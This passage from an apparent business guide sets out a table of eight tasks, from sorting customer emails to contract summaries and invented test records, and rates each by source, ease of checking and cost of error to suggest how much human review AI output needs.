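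The table applies this reasoning to eight tasks. How serious an error would be in each task is a rough judgement, and a company should substitute its own. Two of the tasks are exceptions to the rule that models are better at condensing text than creating it. A contract summary is short and has a source, but no one should sign a contract based on an unchecked summary, because a missing clause can be expensive and neither people nor AI judges catch omissions reliably. Invented customer records for testing software have no source, but they can be used without human review because they don't need to be true and code can check their format.

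| Task | Source supplied? | Ease of checking | Cost of an error | Sensible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting customer emails by topic | Yes | Easy | Low; someone forwards the email | Run unchecked and audit a sample |
| Invoice fields for payment | Yes | Easy, partly by code | Medium; rises with the amount | Run code checks on all; a person reviews doubtful and large invoices |
| Renewal date of a contract | Yes | Easy with a quoted clause | High; perhaps a year's fees | A person checks every date |
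| Notes of an internal meeting | Yes | Easy for those who attended | Usually low | Send to those who attended for correction |
| Contract summary for the person signing | Yes | Hard; omissions require reading the contract | High | Never run unchecked; use a list of required clauses and have a person read the contract |
| Legal question answered from memory | No | Slow; needs the law and someone who can read it | High | Supply the statute, then have a lawyer check the answer |
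| Market report with 40 claims | No | Slow; each claim needs a source | Medium to high | Collect sources first, or write it by hand |
| Invented customer records for testing software | No | Easy; code checks the format | Very low | Run without human review |
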